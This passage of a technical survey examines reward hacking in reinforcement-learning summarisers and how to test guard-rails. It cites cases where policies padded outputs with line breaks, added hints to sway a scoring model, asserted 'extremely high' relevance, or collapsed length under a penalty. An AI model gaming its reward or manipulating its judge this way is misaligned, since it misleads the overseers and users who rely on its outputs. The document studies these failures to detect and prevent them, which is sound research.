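Few studies of guard-rails include a controlled comparison like this one. The rise in the full reward is weak evidence, however, because the team defines that reward to include the penalty. Fewer cut-offs and shorter rewrites would alone raise it by about 1.3 per cent, which is the whole difference. Relevance to clicked videos, which does not include the penalty, rose by 5 per cent. The hedges had apparently been taking up space that more useful words could fill. More than a third of the rewrites still reached the cap.

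If the reward covers only the first part of an over-long summary, the summariser is not penalised for anything it writes after that. A separate check for an end token, like the one in the Summary Loop, fixes this.

### Obeying the length rule and losing the content

Cao and Xie subtract 1 from the reward when a summary hits its 512-token cap. To find out how much of their improvement came from staying within the cap, they also trained a summariser on this penalty alone. Any finished summary scored 0, whatever it contained, and any unfinished one scored −1. The table shows how many problems the second model solved with each kind of summary, over 32 attempts at each of 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

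| Summariser | Summaries cut off at the cap | Median length in tokens | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.6% | 502 | 55.3% |
| Untrained, with a shorter requested length and a higher cap | 31.8% | 513 | 54.6% |
| Trained on the length penalty only | 1.7% | 139 | 48.1% |
| Trained on content and the length penalty | 24.5% | 419 | 59.3% |

The summariser trained only on the penalty followed the rule most closely, but its summaries were the least useful. The second model solved 11.2 percentage points fewer problems with them than with the fully trained summariser's summaries, and 7.2 points fewer than with the untrained summariser's. It solved 53.4 per cent of the problems with no summaries, which was more than it solved with the penalty-only summariser's.

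Under the penalty, a summary that finished at 500 tokens would have scored the same as one that finished at 139. But shorter summaries are less likely to hit the cap by accident, so training made them more common. Behdin and colleagues saw their job-description summariser drift well below its limit in the same way. Once all the sampled summaries finish before the cap, they all score 0, so GRPO has no signal to learn from and nothing pushes the model to restore the lost content.

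The result shows that compliance rate can be a misleading measure of success, since the best summariser in the table hit its cap about 14 times as often as the worst. It does not show how often length penalties damage real systems, because developers would not normally train a summariser this way.

### When confidence pays more than coverage

Distortion can also affect which facts a summary includes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to summarise what LinkedIn knows about a member looking for work. The input averages 5,000 tokens and covers the member's profile, searches and job applications. A larger, frozen model then reads the summary with a job advertisement and predicts whether the member would apply. The correct answer comes from records of whether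 the member applied.

The team needed two guard-rails. With no limit on length, the summaries grew so fast that the team stopped the run early. They then took off

0.00001 × (length − 150)²

from the reward of any summary longer than 150 tokens. A summary of 250 tokens loses 0.1 and one of 450 loses 0.9. The average length settled at about 150 tokens. The policy had also begun to add hints for the scoring model, such as a list of jobs the member might like. The hints always came in a new paragraph, so the team gave a reward of −1 to any summary with more than one paragraph.

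The team compared several rewards, two of which used the same yes-or-no prediction. One paid 1 if the scoring model's answer was correct and 0 if it was not. The other paid for confidence:

r = log p(yes) − log p(no) if the member applied, and r = log p(no) − log p(yes) if not.

If the member did apply, the first reward is the same for a summary that leads the scoring model to a 60 per cent probability of "yes" as for one that leads it to 99 per cent. The second reward gives them 0.4 and 4.6 respectively.

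The confidence reward produced what Arora and colleagues call a selection effect. The summaries concentrated on the member's recent activity and drew little from other sources, because a few decisive facts had the most influence on the probability. One published example, based on synthetic data, describes a system administrator. The summary from the model trained on correct answers mentions Windows, Linux and Azure, while the one from the model trained on confidence omits all three, repeatedly says the member is interested in such jobs, and ends by calling their relevance score "extremely high". That claim adds no information about the member, but it may well sway the scoring model. This summary is a single paragraph of about 120 words, so it meets the paragraph rule and probably the length limit.

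The team also asked a language model to judge the summaries:

| Reward | Accuracy | Coverage of sources | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 89.5% | 80.7% | 94% |
| Confidence | 84.7% | 80.1% | 75% |

The coverage scores hardly differ, which seems to contradict the selection effect, but they measure how many sources leave some trace in the summary, and a vague phrase about the member's "profile" and "experience" might be enough. The scores therefore support the claim that the confidence reward led to repetition and unsupported statements, while the evidence that it led to a loss of detail comes mainly from reading the summaries.

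The limits on the reward may have made the problem worse. To keep training stable, the team clipped the confidence reward to between −4 and 6. The policy writes the summary without the advertisement as input, and members had applied for half of the jobs in the training data. A summary that always pushed the scoring model's probability of "yes" close to 100 per cent would score 6 half the time and −4 the other half, an average of 1. A summary that left "yes" and "no" equally likely would score 0. Symmetrical limits would remove this incentive. Arora and colleagues do not discuss the incentive, and reaching the upper limit takes a probability above 99.7 per cent, so its effect on training is uncertain.

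### Gaming the unit of length

Whether a length limit works also depends on what it counts. In two failed runs by Huang and colleagues, the policy ran words together without spaces. A program that splits text at spaces would count a whole sentence written this way as one word, so a policy that wrote like this could fit several hundred words into a 50-word limit.

This is an analytical point, not an observed case of gaming, since those runs had a token limit. Other units have weaknesses too. A sentence limit permits long sentences, a character limit encourages abbreviations, and a token limit can encourage clipped notes without articles or verbs.

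A model can also earn a reward for length by adding empty text. *Chart-RVR* (2025) describes a model trained to explain its reasoning about charts, with a reward for longer explanations. In some runs, the model padded its explanations with line breaks, each of which counted as a token. The developers responded by giving half the reward at 100 tokens and the full reward only above a higher threshold, so that the explanations would lengthen gradually. This reduced the early pressure to write more, but line breaks still counted towards the length. Excluding them from the count would address the problem more directly, though the model could still pad its explanations with repeated words.

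### The general argument against relying on rules

These cases suggest a general argument with three premises:

1. The reward overrates some texts for reasons that none of the rules covers.
2. Training finds texts that the reward overrates.
3. Each rule removes only the fault it names.

If all three hold, enough training will produce summaries that obey every rule and still game the reward.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues similarly expect training to exploit a reward's blind spots more effectively as models become more capable, and they call ad-hoc patches insufficient. They sort exploits into four levels: surface features such as length, shortcuts that imitate good reasoning, manipulation of the judge, and tampering with the tests or tools that produce the score. The query rewriter's hedges belong to the first level, and the claim of an "extremely high" relevance score probably belongs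 to the third.

*Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* reports that its job-description summariser tended to write in English even when the original was not. The reward model had been trained on English descriptions, and the prompt was also in English. A length penalty does nothing to prevent this behaviour, which may not matter when another program reads the summary but would matter to a person who doesn't read English.

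The third premise is slightly too strong, because a rule can have useful side effects. The query rewriter's length penalty discouraged hedging, although it did not mention hedges. Side effects can also be bad. In the translation experiments of Pang and colleagues, the model went from overusing ellipses to overusing "conduct", although the researchers had retrained the reward instead of adding a rule.

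The second premise is the hardest to establish because it is a claim about what training does, and the existence of overrated texts does not prove it.

### What the hackability theorem proves

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if changing the policy can raise one and lower the other. Their main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an "open set", roughly a region in which every probability can move a little in any direction. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

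Even a reward that ranks every individual summary correctly can fail this strict condition. Suppose a policy can write three summaries, A, B and C. Readers value them at 1, 0.6 and 0, while the proxy reward scores them 1, 0.4 and 0.

| Policy | Average value to readers | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Writes A half the time and C half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |

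The proxy ranks the three summaries correctly, but training that moved from the first policy to the second would raise the proxy score while making the summaries less valuable to readers.

The proof relies on a policy's average reward being a weighted sum, where the weights are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If those weights can change in every direction and the two rewards rank some policies differently, some small change will raise one sum and lower the other.

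This result also applies to guard-rails. Adding a penalty produces a new proxy, which is also hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as readers would. A hard cap removes long texts, but the policy can still vary the probabilities of all the shorter ones, so the theorem still applies. It also applies under a KL limit, which leaves an open region of policies around the starting model. Skalse and colleagues also prove that considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not help.

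Real summarisers may not meet the theorem's assumptions. For example, the theorem requires the reward to depend only on the current state and action, but the Summary Loop's template penalty depends on the last 100 summaries.

A more serious gap is that a neural network cannot adjust every probability independently. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10²²⁵ possible texts of 48 tokens, while a network has at most trillions of parameters. The policies it can represent therefore probably do not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues give no general rule for infinite sets without one, only two examples, one where a pair of rewards is unhackable and one where it is not.

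"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that for any true reward and any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, some imperfect but useful proxy is unhackable. This applies to a developer choosing between ten saved versions of a summariser, but it does not guarantee that the developer's own proxy is unhackable.

Even where the theorem applies, hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking" (Skalse and colleagues). Their definition counts any reversal, even one too small for readers to notice. It also counts cases where the proxy underrates an excellent policy, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. The theorem therefore supports the first premise of the general argument but not the second.

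### KL penalties and extreme errors

A KL penalty might seem to avoid the problem of listing faults. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that its protection depends on how extreme the reward's errors can be. They write the proxy reward as

U = V + X,

where V is the true value of a text and X is the error.

Errors are light-tailed if their probability falls at least exponentially as they get larger, as in a normal distribution. They are heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly, so enormous errors are rare but not negligible. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. If the true value is light-tailed, such a policy's texts are on average no better than the starting model's.

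A policy can game the reward within the limits by writing ordinary text nearly all the time and, very rarely, an extremely overrated text. Suppose the error in the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the starting model, and the policy raises that probability to 1/t.

| Size of error targeted (t) | How often the starting model exceeds it | How often the policy exceeds it | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
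|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | About 2 | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | About 2 | 0.0008 |

The larger error gives the same gain with about a fortieth of the divergence. With a light tail, a larger error doesn't reduce the divergence in this way. If the probability of exceeding t is e^(−t), a gain of about 1 requires a divergence of about 1, however large the error.

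If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the best policy's average true value grows without bound as the KL penalty is relaxed. The contrast between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors also appears, under slightly stronger assumptions, when a program keeps only the texts whose reward exceeds a high threshold.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed in most tests, although one result for random text was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. Using the best sequence in 1 per cent of outputs would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. The catastrophic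 case therefore seems unlikely with reward models like these.

The positive result assumes that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be false in practice. A preference for length is a clear example in summarisation, because longer summaries often include more useful content, so the error and the quality rise together. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

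They note that a bounded reward also prevents the catastrophic case. Many summarisation rewards are bounded. For example, a coverage score cannot exceed 1, and LinkedIn clipped its confidence reward. But bounds do not prevent ordinary gaming, as LinkedIn's repetitive summaries show.

The analysis also implies that subtracting 2 points from a faulty text's score makes little difference if the score is 1,000 points too high. Replacing the score with a fixed −1, as Huang and colleagues did for unfinished summaries, removes the incentive to produce such text, however large the error.

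### Replies to the argument

Stopping training early may keep the model from finding the remaining errors in the reward. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues found that moderate training improved summaries, while heavier training made them worse. Cao and Xie trained for only 80 steps, about one pass through their data.

This defence is harder to maintain for a system in continuous use. The query rewriter makes only one pass through each week's data, but each run starts from the model already in use, so small changes can build up over months. Average length rose gradually from week to week during the pilot.

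Another reply is that developers can add rules as faults appear. The forum post *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty* argues more generally that most measures work only because people notice when they stop tracking what matters and then improve them. Wen and colleagues added rules in this way for the query rewriter. They now replace the current model only if three reward measures improve and four other measures, including average length and the share of rewrites cut off, stay within set ranges. Over five months they accepted 16 of 20 weekly candidates. They rejected three because of the non-reward measures and one because its main reward had fallen.

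The team caught the original problem because it showed up in length and cut-offs, which they were already measuring. If the policy had hedged without writing longer queries, neither measure would have changed. Adding rules later therefore works best for faults that are easy to count. Invented details in a fluent summary are much harder to notice, and a fault may already have affected many readers by the time a rule exists.

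Training may also produce no serious gaming. Some audits have found none, and several of the systems described here improved on measures that were not part of their rewards. For mathematics problems, Cao and Xie used a fixed program to compare the numerical facts in each summary with the original working. In the larger of their two set-ups, training raised the share of facts kept from 22 to 27 per cent. It also cut the share of unsupported or contradictory items in the summaries, which the reward did not count directly, from 29.5 to 6.8 per cent.

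LinkedIn's results are consistent with this. When the summariser was rewarded for correct answers, the company's existing model predicted members' behaviour better from the summaries than from hand-built features, although this task is close to the one the reward measured. Twenty employees also rated the summaries of their own profiles at 4.0 out of 5 for content and 4.05 for accuracy. When Arora and colleagues used the confidence reward on the same task, the summaries became repetitive and less accurate.

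## How to test whether a guard-rail has worked

While training LinkedIn's profile summariser, Arora and colleagues tracked the reward on held-out examples. It rose substantially under all three rewards they tried, including the confidence reward. They found only by reading the summaries that the confidence reward had made the model neglect most of its sources. A developer who tests a guard-rail with only one kind of evidence can be misled in the same way.

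### Trigger rates

A trigger rate is the share of summaries in which a rule detects the fault it targets. A low rate shows that the fault is rare, provided the detector works, but reveals little about the rest of the summary. For example, *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* reports counts of long, repetitive outputs from several versions of a half-billion-parameter model on Multi-News, a collection of related news articles with human-written summaries.

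| Training | Looping outputs | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.37% | 7.3 | 0.842 |
| Human summaries only | 3.92% | 14.3 | 0.852 |
| Reinforcement learning, human-preference reward | 0.07% | 7.0 | 0.819 |
| Reinforcement learning, ROUGE reward | 0.52% | 12.7 | 0.849 |
| Reinforcement learning, topic reward | 0.12% | 11.0 | 0.845 |

The version trained on a human-preference reward looped least, yet it scored below the untrained model on both measures of similarity to the human summaries. The version trained only on human summaries looped most and had the highest scores in the table. (To save computing time, the team gave the preference model key topics in place of the source documents, which may explain why it was such a poor guide.)

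A trigger rate should also be compared with the rate before training, which the Summary Loop does not report. On Multi-XScience, a collection of scientific abstracts, the untrained model looped in only 0.04 per cent of its outputs, or about 2 of 5,093. A rate of zero there after training is therefore almost no evidence that a guard-rail worked.

The definition of the fault matters too. The team gives outputs of more than 2,500 tokens as an example of what it counted, so it would probably not have counted a summary that repeated one sentence five times and then stopped.

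### Runs without the guard-rail

To find out what a guard-rail changed, a developer has to train the same model again without it, which researchers call an ablation. *How2Everything* (2026) reports one for models that write step-by-step instructions. The reward included a judgement of the instructions and a length term. The length term had its full value within a band around the length of a reference text and fell exponentially outside it. The reference texts averaged 97 tokens.

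| Model | Length term | Average tokens | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Yes | 98 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | No | 130 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Yes | 97 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | No | 149 | 67.0 |

The length term clearly controlled length, but its effect on quality is harder to assess because scores were much higher without it. *How2Everything* treats the extra points as gaming through verbosity, which is plausible, since a longer answer gives a judge more to approve of. However, longer instructions may also be more complete, and the benchmark score is too similar to the training reward to distinguish between these explanations. The runs without the length term were also preliminary, so other settings may have differed.

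An ablation needs a measure of quality that the policy did not train on. It also needs repeated runs, because one run with the guard-rail and one without can differ by chance. Huang and colleagues trained their 1-billion-parameter summariser from four random starting points, and two of the runs produced over-optimised policies. A developer who compared just one run of each kind could easily have credited the guard-rail with a difference caused by the starting point.

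### Measures that were not the reward

A higher reward shows mainly that the optimiser worked, which is why UniEval was a weak test of hypervolume optimisation. The evidence for the topic-guided summariser partly shares this weakness. Its reward combines topic coverage (how well the summary's topics match those of the documents) and topic precision (the same match measured from the summary's side), and the team also reports both as results. When they trained separate versions on each half of the reward, each version scored higher on the half it was trained on and lower on the other. On Multi-News, the version trained on coverage scored 0.543 for coverage and 0.671 for precision, while the version trained on precision scored 0.534 and 0.682.

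The team also had GPT-4.1 compare summaries of 100 examples from each collection. On Multi-News it preferred the topic-trained model to the untrained one in 79 or 69 cases, depending on the order of the two summaries. But the prompt asked which summary was "more topically aligned with the source documents", so the judge was assessing much the same quality that the reward measured.

ROUGE and BERTScore are better evidence here, because they compare the summary with a human-written one and were not part of this model's reward. ROUGE-1 on Multi-News rose from 27.2 to 39.6, while BERTScore rose only from 0.842 to 0.845. Some of the ROUGE gain may come from length alone, since the reward also kept summaries near a target length and ROUGE is sensitive to length.

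An outside measure can have blind spots. The team tried an entailment-based score and found that it sometimes rated human summaries below those of an untrained model, which had closely followed the first paragraph of the source. On scientific abstracts, GPT-4.1 preferred the untrained model to the one trained on human summaries in 71 or 89 of 100 comparisons, again depending on order. The team attributes this to the same copying, which made the untrained model's text read smoothly. The model trained on human summaries tended to repeat citation placeholders. A summariser that had learned to copy opening paragraphs might do well on both tests, so a developer worried about copying should measure it directly.

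### Fixed-length contests and ROUGE

Early summarisation contests kept differences in length from confusing comparisons by giving every entry the same amount of space. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran one series, the Document Understanding Conferences, from 2001. NIST's *DUC 2004* explains the rule with a hypothetical application that has a fixed amount of room for a summary. NIST cut off text beyond the limit before scoring because the application could not use it, and gave no bonus for shorter summaries because they would waste space. The limits were 75 bytes for very short summaries and 665 bytes for summaries of a group of articles. NIST derived both from summaries that people had written the year before.

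The limit also suited the metric. ROUGE then usually measured recall, which extra words can never lower.

Over, Dang and Harman (2007) report in *DUC in context* that the first contests, in 2001 and 2002, set targets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 words for summaries of several documents. Scores were generally lower for shorter targets, but the systems' relative performance changed little. According to Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating multiple system summary lengths*, organisers mostly stopped testing several lengths because they assumed that writing human references for each would cost too much.

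Researchers later stopped fixing the length of neural summarisers' output and switched from ROUGE recall to F1, which should penalise padding. Sun, Shapira and colleagues tested this in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (2019) by making four systems write summaries of different lengths on CNN/Daily Mail. F1 rose steeply with length at first and declined only gradually beyond about 100 words. Most systems of the time wrote less than that, so writing more could still raise their scores.

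Sun and colleagues proposed dividing each system's F1 by the F1 of randomly chosen sentences of the same average length. They applied this to 16 systems, six of which appear here with ROUGE-1 on a scale of 0 to 100:

| System | Average words | ROUGE-1 F1 | Random sentences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted sentences, then compressed | 43 | 36.2 | 24.5 | 1.47 |
| TextRank, 50-word limit | 50 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 1.33 |
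| Bottom-Up | 55 | 41.2 | 27.2 | 1.52 |
| TextRank, 70-word limit | 71 | 36.3 | 28.8 | 1.26 |
| Extracted sentences, uncompressed | 82 | 40.9 | 29.6 | 1.38 |
| First three sentences of the article | 85 | 40.1 | 29.6 | 1.35 |

Across the full set, length alone raised the score of random sentences by about 5 points, more than many published improvements. Compressing the extracted sentences seems to have made that system worse when judged by plain F1 but better when judged by the ratio. The ratio isn't neutral either, because, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, a system that writes short summaries can more easily beat a random baseline by a large factor.

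The same problem affects human ratings. In a pilot study, Sun and colleagues asked people to rate the opening sentences of news articles, cut at limits between 50 and 110 words. Informativeness ratings rose with the limit, from 4.1 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale, although the method of choosing sentences stayed the same. Verbosity ratings showed no clear trend, so the raters apparently gave credit for the added content without consistently objecting to the added words.

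The best length for F1 also depends on the task. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) found that, for headlines made from the first words of a sentence, ROUGE F1 peaked at about 18 words. The usual 8-word baseline scored 4.2 points lower on ROUGE-1. The paper recommends comparing only systems with outputs in the same length bracket.

### When the longer system wins overall

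Suppose a developer trains one summariser with a length penalty and one without. A judge compares 100 summaries from each with human-written ones. The developer then sorts the results by whether the system's summary was shorter or longer than the human one. (The figures are invented.)

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Wins among shorter summaries | 6 of 20 (30%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |
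| Wins among longer summaries | 48 of 80 (60%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Wins overall | 54 of 100 (54%) | 41 of 100 (41%) |

The summariser without the penalty leads by 13 points overall but trails by 5 in each band. It leads overall because it writes four fifths of its summaries in the band where every system does better. If each system had written half its summaries in each band and kept its win rate within each, the one with the penalty would have led by 50 per cent to 45.

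This reversal, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox, does not prove that the penalty improved the summaries. One system may write long summaries mostly for complicated documents, so the two systems' long summaries would cover different kinds of documents. Summaries within a wide band can also differ greatly in length, and a band with 20 summaries gives an imprecise win rate. Huang and colleagues reduced the first problem by plotting win rates against the ratio of each summary's length to the length of the human summary of the same post.

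Some evaluations control length beforehand. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), which studies how language models judge summaries, keeps only articles whose human summaries have between 95 and 105 words and asks the models for 100. The filter leaves just 286 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Models may not write the 100 words requested, so a developer using this method should report the lengths they produced.

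*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) asks the model for Reddit summaries of fewer than 48 words and counts any summary above 48 as a loss. This cut-off removes the benefit of exceeding the limit, but a 45-word summary can still beat a 25-word one because it has room for more content.

### Length-controlled win rates

A regression can use all the comparisons at once, as Stiennon and colleagues did for their Reddit summaries. A later version comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a chat model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The regression is

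log-odds that the model wins = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x.

The first term compares the general quality of the model, m, with that of the baseline, b. In the second term, ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. Because tanh levels off, a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term adjusts for instructions on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak.

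As in the Reddit study, setting the length term to zero gives the preference at equal length. The program does this for each instruction and averages the resulting probabilities. Suppose the quality term is 0.2, φ is 0.5, the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the last term is zero. The length term is then 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38, and the total of 0.58 gives a win rate of 64 per cent, compared with 55 per cent without the length term.

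Dubois and colleagues tested length control by asking the same models for concise or detailed answers. One GPT-4 version's ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9 per cent for concise answers to 64.3 per cent for detailed ones. With length control, it ranged from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent. Length control also raised the win rate's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

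The correction can be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of a set of GPT-4 answers down to a few characters, except good ones about as long as the baseline's. The ordinary win rate was 3.7 per cent, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9 per cent at equal length. Restricting the size of φ reduced the predicted rate to 12.2 per cent. Averaging the win rates for longer and shorter answers, much as in the invented example, was more vulnerable, and the same trick raised its score by 40.8 points. A summariser that produced near-empty text on difficult documents might get similar undeserved credit, so a developer should always also report the uncorrected win rate and the share of near-empty summaries.

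*TokenRatio* (2026), which includes Reddit summaries among its data sets, defines a length-controlled win rate using the same kind of regression. Setting the length term to zero removes any bias towards length, but if readers preferred a longer summary because the extra words included an important fact, it removes that advantage too.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) tested the effect of length more directly by changing it. In its original pairs of generated texts, the better text was almost always the longer one, and people preferred it 66.9 per cent of the time. Some of the same people later judged pairs again after the researchers had reversed which text was longer, and preference for the better text on those pairs fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent. The midpoint, 57.0 per cent, estimates the preference with length balanced, so about two thirds of the better text's original lead on those pairs was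 associated with length. Even this experiment can't separate a bias towards length from the value of the extra content.

### An audit of 200 summaries

Human readers can find faults that no detector covers, such as the run-together words in Huang and colleagues' failed runs. The researchers could tell something was wrong from the low win rate an outside judge gave the summaries, and they identified the problem by reading them.

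The topic-guided summariser had a more targeted audit. A policy rewarded for matching topics might learn to stuff its summaries with topic words, so two of the authors read 200 randomly chosen summaries from their trained models and found none that repeated such words excessively. They suggest that the length reward helped "to some extent" because it encouraged the model to emit its end token before it could start looping on a topic word.

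*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* does not report a run without the length reward, which would be needed to test that explanation. It states that every reinforcement-learning run included the length reward, and its ablations change only the topic reward.

The looping rates don't settle the question either. All the reinforcement-learning versions looped less than the untrained model on Multi-News, but they shared the training method, the KL penalty and the length reward, and any of these could have reduced the looping.

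The topic reward may also have offered little incentive for repetition. A separate model extracts five topics from each summary, and the reward depends on the closest match for each topic. Once a summary has matched a topic, mentioning it again should add little. Under this reward, a bare list of topics is a more likely form of gaming than one topic repeated many times.

The audit's result also has a statistical limit. If the true rate of a fault is p, the chance of finding none in 200 random summaries is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

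p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015.

At 95 per cent confidence, the audit therefore leaves room for a true rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, or about 84 of the 5,622 examples in the Multi-News test set. When a sample contains no cases, the upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 summaries with no cases among them.

This calculation assumes that the readers would have noticed every case. If they noticed only half, the upper limit would double to about 3 per cent. The sample also came from more than one model, so the limit for any single model is higher. With 50 summaries from one model, it would be almost 6 per cent.

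A small audit can easily miss a known fault such as looping. The topic-trained model looped in 0.12 per cent of its outputs, so a random sample of 200 would contain no looping outputs about 79 per cent of the time.

A run without the length reward would have supported the team's explanation only if its fault rate had been fairly high. If readers had also checked 200 summaries from that run, they would have had to find at least six faulty summaries, against none with the length reward, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

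### A test procedure

A developer with a new guard-rail for a summariser could test it as follows.

1. Write down the fault and the rule that detects it. Run the detector on summaries from the starting model, then read 50 that it flags and 50 that it passes to estimate how often it is wrong. If the fault hardly ever occurs, wait until training produces it before adding the guard-rail.
2. Choose the quality measures before training. At least one should share neither a model nor a formula with the reward. Decide how large a loss of quality would be acceptable.
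3. Train with and without the guard-rail, using at least three random starting points for each version and keeping the data, the other rewards and the KL penalty the same. If there are several guard-rails, remove them one at a time.
4. Have every model summarise the same unseen documents, with any generation-time block on repetition switched off. Record the trigger rate, the spread of lengths, and the shares of summaries that are near-empty or reach the cap.
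5. Compare quality overall and within narrow bands of length relative to the human summary, and report how many summaries fall in each band. If some bands are nearly empty, fit a regression and give the uncorrected result beside it.
6. Ask people to choose between summaries of the same document from the two versions, without telling them which is which. If a language model does the judging, show it each pair in both orders.
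7. Read 300 random summaries from a single model alongside their sources, noting anything wrong and not only the listed fault. Finding no case of a fault rules out a rate above about 1 per cent, if the readers miss nothing. Read the 50 summaries with the highest rewards as well, since gaming is most likely to appear there, but leave them out of the estimated rate.
8. Keep the guard-rail if the fault is reliably rarer with it than without it and the loss of quality stays within the limit set in step 2. If the reading turns up a new fault, write a detector for it and run that detector on the summaries from both versions, to see whether the guard-rail caused the fault or merely failed to prevent it.
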